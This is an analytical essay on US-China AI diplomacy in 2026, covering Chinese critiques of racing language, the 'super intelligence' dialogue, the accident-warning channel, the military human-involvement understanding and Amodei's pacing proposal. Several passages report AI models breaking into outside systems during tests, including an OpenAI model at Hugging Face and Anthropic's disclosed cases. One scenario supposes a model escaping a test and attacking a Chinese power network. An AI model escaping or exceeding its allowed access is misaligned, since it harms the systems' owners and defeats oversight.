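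*Beyond the AI Race*, by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, makes the fullest Chinese argument against racing language. Xiao objects that such language obscures how much the two countries' research depends on shared talent, suppliers and open software, and that it rewards speed over safety. She is most concerned that racing language leads officials to see even precautions as offensive moves. An AI failure would then be especially dangerous, because a malfunction can look like an attack and automated systems leave little time to check which it is. She proposes small steps such as joint exercises, an agreed vocabulary and a way to communicate during AI accidents.

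Xiao objects to the idea that one side's gain must be the other's loss. That idea applies to market share as well as military dominance, so replacing one American framing with the other would not answer her objection.

The political scientist Jinghan Zeng (2025) argues in *ChatGPT as a security threat* that the commercial chatbot's success by itself made Chinese officials fear losing ground in technology, as well as losing the Party's control of ideas and its hold on power. They regulated generative AI at home and pushed Chinese developers to catch up. DeepSeek's success then frightened Americans. Zeng describes the exchange as a security dilemma.

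OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China, so it had taken no Chinese customers, but officials were alarmed because a system that answers people's questions can also shape their politics. For a one-party state, the spread of American models is a political problem as well as a lost sale, so the Party has reason to dislike the White House's goal even if that goal is only to win the world's users. Beijing responded by blocking ChatGPT and supporting Chinese chatbots, which was still far short of violence.

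The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported that Beijing had dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Yet Thorbecke also notes that a new Chinese safety framework includes a warning about AI development that accelerates itself. Chinese officials evidently take the danger seriously, even though they distrust American calls to slow down.

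### Commerce or containment

Chinese writers mostly treat the American stack as a monopoly that Washington protects by law. Qing Yuan complains that "individual countries" have stretched the idea of national security to cover AI, imposed repeated export controls and formed exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. The Xinhua reporter Zhang Xiaoru (张, 2026, *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系*) accuses a few rich countries of building technical barriers to keep their monopoly. Both describe containment that harms China's development but not its survival.

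The Trump administration's offer to sell the whole AI stack to members of "America's AI alliance" fits the complaint about clubs, as does its treatment of its own companies. Zhou Li wrote for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club (周, 2026, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*) that Washington sees AI as an important tool of national security and has moved away from leaving the industry alone. Zhou's examples include Bessent's discussions about putting roughly 5% of leading AI companies' shares into a vehicle chosen by the government, and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Partial state ownership would make it harder to regard these companies as ordinary businesses.

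Zhong Yan argues that America's market-led approach pays too little attention to safety, and blames it for the Hugging Face break-in. In this view, a United States that cared only about customers would be less hostile but more reckless.

China is also competing for users, and its state media use Krishnan's measure when it favours China. Zhang cited OpenRouter data showing that since February 2026 developers on the platform had sent more tokens a week through Chinese models than through American ones. In July China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). The organization offers infrastructure and training to developing countries, which Washington's export programme also aims to win as customers.

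In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng compares free Chinese models to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the Communists won the villages before taking the towns. The models would first draw in foreign developers and poorer countries. This is a plan for market share, but an American who read only the slogan could easily mistake it for something more hostile, just as a Chinese reader could misread the American phrase "global dominance".

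Both governments therefore have something close to a market-share strategy, and neither trusts the other's. Even so, the remedies China proposes in these texts are cheap models, domestic chips and new international bodies, which fit a government that feels held back far better than one that expects to be conquered. This modestly supports the market-share argument. Rendall and colleagues warn that it may not last, because even if China isn't racing now, it could feel compelled to if the story of a race spreads.

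### What outsiders cannot see

Chinese authorities publish what they want people to read. The Party releases summaries of Politburo study sessions, for example, but not the discussions. Outsiders don't know what the intelligence services tell Xi about American laboratories, how much computing power the army has, or whether any official has studied what China should do if an American company started an intelligence explosion. The last question matters most for the risk of preventive attack, and a government would be least likely to publish its thinking on it.

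The absence of a crash programme to build AGI from the plans is therefore weak evidence that China doesn't have one. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 20% chance that China has a secret crash programme, and estimates how likely various signs would be with and without one.

| Sign | Likelihood with a programme | Likelihood without one | Belief after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such programme in any public plan | 80% | 90% | 18% |
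| Laboratories automate most of their coding | 95% | 80% | 23% |
| The country's best chips go to one guarded site | 30% | 2% | 79% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Official documents and coding agents hardly change the estimate because both would look much the same whether or not a secret programme existed. The movement of chips, people and electricity would be much stronger evidence, and governments can partly observe it. A secret programme could still go unnoticed if it spread its work over many ordinary data centres.

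American analysts also tend to look in China for the signs they would expect from Americans. *American Affairs* complained that they grade the race by benchmark scores, data centres and the arrival date of AGI, and rarely by what China emphasises. It considered Beijing's wish for international leadership in AI "beyond dispute". The dispute is about what kind of leadership Beijing wants. Chinese leaders may not have settled that themselves, in which case there is no fixed intention to discover.

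## September to December 2026: superintelligence enters official language

In September 2026 the Trump administration began calling AI "super intelligence". Bostrom and Aschenbrenner had used "superintelligence" for a machine that could let one country dominate the others, so the term is an odd choice for describing a competition for market share. That month the administration also agreed to hold regular talks with China about the risks of AI and to set up a channel for warnings about accidents. The timing counts against the idea that commercial language calms a rivalry and strategic language inflames it.

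### From Beijing to Washington

The United States and China began planning AI talks before superintelligence entered official language. Trump and Xi agreed to open the talks at their Beijing summit in May, according to the Washington Examiner's July report, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Neither government explicitly mentioned technology in its account of the summit, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Biden's officials had held such talks in 2024, but Trump's had not. In *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, Stan (2026) expected little from the planned talks, because the leaders had signed nothing on AI in May and the chips Washington had licensed were still not reaching China.

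Trump mostly described the contest as a matter of rank. "We're way ahead of number two," he said in August (The Morung Express, *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump*, 2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race. This description fits neither framing well, because it leaves open whether first place would bring market share or a decisive advantage.

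On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also proposed renaming AI "super intelligence", and the State Department adopted the name almost at once, according to the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Trump uses the name for all AI, including chatbots that answer billing questions, so although it sounds more alarming than "AI", it doesn't imply any new capability.

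Two days later Xi came to the White House. That morning Trump wrote online that superintelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice. A few hours later Xi stood next to him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that Trump's public position also differed from what his own officials were doing. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had just met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

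### One agreement in two vocabularies

The White House published its list of results late on 25 September as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's list followed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two passages on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together, are nearly identical except for the name they give the technology.

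| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The new term | Both sides agreed to use it | China respects the American choice |

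The last row shows a real discrepancy between the two governments' accounts. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice of term. The spokesperson added that the technology was still advancing and that the parties could seek consensus as it did, which may have been a polite way to call the name premature. Chinese officials kept writing "AI", but there is no sign that Beijing took the new name as a threat.

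The governments also differ slightly about the basis of their relationship. In May the White House based strategic stability on "fairness and reciprocity", as Liu noted. By September Xinhua reported an agreement on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Chinese officials often use "respect" to include respect for their political system and their claim to Taiwan, so the extra word could matter more to Beijing than anything in the passage on AI.

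The Chinese list also includes an agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This item has more to do with strategic stability in the narrow sense.

The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that Trump had turned down such calls despite the progress at the summit, and had instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies. In September he had said he wanted to avoid new guardrails to preserve American leadership. His refusal is more consistent with the progress at the summit than it looks, because telling China about an accident does not reduce the American lead, while a shared limit on training might reduce it considerably.

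### What a warning line can do

Suppose an American model escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to American computers. They can't easily tell whether it is an accident or the start of an attack, and in a crisis over Taiwan they might assume it is an attack. A quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation.

A claim that an attack was an accident is hard to trust, because a government that had launched it on purpose would say the same. Suppose Beijing thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. It expects Washington to send a prompt warning after 60% of real accidents and a false one in 20% of deliberate attacks. A warning then lowers Beijing's estimate that the attack was deliberate from 50% to 25%, while silence raises it to 67%. A channel for such warnings can therefore increase suspicion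 if nobody uses it, because the other side has come to expect one.

Washington can warn Beijing only about accidents it knows of. Rossiyskaya Gazeta pointed out that American models had attacked computer systems in the United States and Mexico that year, and that their developers had been slow to notice. If developers noticed so few accidents that Washington could warn Beijing of only 25% of them, a warning would lower Beijing's estimate only to 44%, and silence would hardly change it. These numbers are invented, but the channel seems to depend on monitoring inside AI companies at least as much as on diplomacy. A warning would also be more believable if it included something useful, such as technical details that let the Chinese engineers shut the intruder out.

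Neither government has explained how the channel will work. Berkowitz wrote in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

The line is also useful only if both sides are willing to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular meetings might build that habit, which could make the dialogue more valuable than the line, though the line attracted most of the attention.

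### Shenzhen

Bessent set out the American aims for the next meeting in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and warned against "illusions" about their differences.

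Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Washington's new restrictions on Chinese use of overseas data centres took effect that day, and *Qiushi* had published its warning about an intelligence explosion three days earlier. The meeting was friendly despite both. According to Ng, Trump told Xi, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." In Fearon's terms, this promise expires when Trump's term ends in January 2029, because a friendship would not bind his successor.

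Chinese officials presented AI as one subject among many. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi asked for more communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, and that Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship of strategic stability.

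There is little support for the claim in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders agreed at the meeting to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety. The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in the Chinese account or in the Reuters report of what Bessent said the next day, and such an agreement fits badly with Trump's refusals in September and October. According to the same BigGo article, Trump said that he and Xi discussed superintelligence with great interest but did not go into a definition. Without better evidence, "minimum guardrails" is best read as a loose description of the dialogue and the channel.

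Bessent described a different result to the television network CNBC on 20 November. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries three versions of the commitment, all from the same interview:

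- humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved

These versions would permit very different weapons. Many warships carry guns that automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. The first version seems to forbid that, while the other two allow it. If a general ordered an attack by a thousand drones and let them choose their own targets for six hours, that would satisfy the third version, since a person launched the operation, but break the first. "Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who has four seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

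The understanding is broader than the one between Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is much vaguer. It would be most useful for preventing a machine from starting a war on its own. It would be less useful against Brundage's "flash war", because automated systems can escalate through small moves, none of which need count as a major operation. Neither country can inspect the other's software to check whether a person still has to approve such an operation.

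China has described the commitment differently. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, but its account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. The difference matters inside China because an officer who opposed automating part of the command system could cite a published commitment by Xi much more easily than a remark by the American treasury secretary. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

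In the same interview Bessent said this agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He thought American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. He also wanted restrictions on chips and on remote access to them. The administration was therefore talking to Beijing about accidents while trying harder to stay ahead of it.

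### From the entente to pacing

The argument over how fast to develop AI had meanwhile divided American industry. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei had proposed an "entente" of democracies that would build powerful AI first and bargain from strength. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

On 23 September Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council. "No leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone," Amodei said, according to Roytburg. He wanted governments to start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to check each other's promises, and then a worldwide alert system. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. That weakens a common defence of racing, that no company can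 slow down alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, to place evaluators inside the laboratories and to let the government block dangerous training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor, but he opposed a general pause. His company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and he said that no incident had prompted the delay.

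Amodei's position shifted as AI advanced, but Anthropic still argued in 2026 that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China. In 2024 he thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026, and a plan to build it first made sense while it was still some way off. By late 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of AI research, so he had to think about what a company should do once it has a lead. Aschenbrenner had already argued that a wide lead would leave time for safety work, and pacing is one way to use that time.

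America's lead limits how long its companies can wait, however. If America is seven and a half months ahead, the middle of the range David Sacks gave in June, and each generation of models requires a 75-day wait, then three waits use up the whole lead. This overstates the loss, because companies would keep working on other things in the meantime. But waiting still changes China's role. In the entente, China is the adversary that America must outrun before offering it a deal. Once American companies are pacing themselves, how long they can continue depends on whether Chinese companies do the same, or on whether chip controls hold them back.

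Beijing may not see much difference between the two plans. If the United States withheld chips and then slowed down with a comfortable lead, China would still be behind, and some Chinese officials already see calls for caution as an attempt to contain their country. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss an offer to pace development together, with inspections on both sides.

Pacing affects the risk of war in a way that has little to do with framing. The market-share framing is meant to persuade a rival that the shift in power will be small. A compulsory wait between generations of AI systems would make the shift slower, which in Fearon's model also favours peace, even if both governments believed that superintelligence would decide everything. One company's delay slows the shift very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the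 Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

Sacks, who still advises Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He has a point about who could comply. Roytburg, who isn't defending Sacks, also observed that extensive testing and verification are easiest for a few well-funded companies. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. But Anthropic gave up time on its own next model even though competitors were close behind. And even if the plan serves the companies' interests, a system able to improve itself might still need watching.

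Pakistan's foreign minister raised an objection that Sacks did not, telling the council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan belongs to the AI organisation that China launched in July. Many of the poorer countries that both powers want as customers probably share Pakistan's suspicion.

### Why cooperation grew as the language sharpened

This combination has a Cold War precedent. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed an agreement to prevent incidents at sea in 1972. They wanted to avoid an accidental war because each believed that the other threatened its survival. They also kept competing, and the Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 by 1986. High stakes can encourage both an arms build-up and precautions against accidents, so a new hotline is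 poor evidence that a rivalry has become less dangerous.

Trump and Xi may also have both come to fear AI. Bessent's talk of shared risks supports this, as do Xi's repeated appeals for human control and the essay in *Qiushi*. But governments afraid of losing control of AI would want to limit what their laboratories build, and Trump refused to discuss that. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators instead thought Washington had asked for talks because it was afraid of losing the race.

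The security incidents of mid-2026 help explain the part of the agreement about a channel for reporting incidents. In July an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, and by September Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its own models had entered outside systems during tests. After that, such a channel was an obvious thing to propose. The incidents can't explain why the two leaders agreed in May to hold talks, because most of the public knew nothing of such break-ins then.

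Trade bargaining explains the timing and the people involved. Bessent and He Lifeng handled AI alongside tariffs, at meetings meant to preserve the trade truce. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) describes a truce extended by only two months, Chinese farm purchases behind schedule and rare-earth deliveries falling short. Xi also wanted looser chip controls. With so much unsettled, both leaders needed results that required few concessions, and an agreement to exchange views on AI was one. China listed it among eight achievements, along with two pandas for the Atlanta zoo. Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives*, judged that the visit had showcased personal diplomacy rather than big breakthroughs.

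The words may also have had hardly any effect. The White House renamed the technology, Beijing kept the old name, and both agreed to the same talks and the same channel. Washington still tightened its chip rules two months later. If so, there is no puzzle to solve, but the market-share argument also loses support, because it depends on official language having an effect.

Most likely, the leaders wanted calm for the sake of trade, the break-ins gave their officials a practical problem to work on, and the new name mostly reflected Trump's taste. That makes the autumn of 2026 a poor test of whether strategic language inflames a rivalry, because Trump never told Beijing that super intelligence would let America dominate it. A harder test is close, because Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed but the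 two governments kept warning each other about AI accidents, trade would look like a much weaker explanation for the cooperation.
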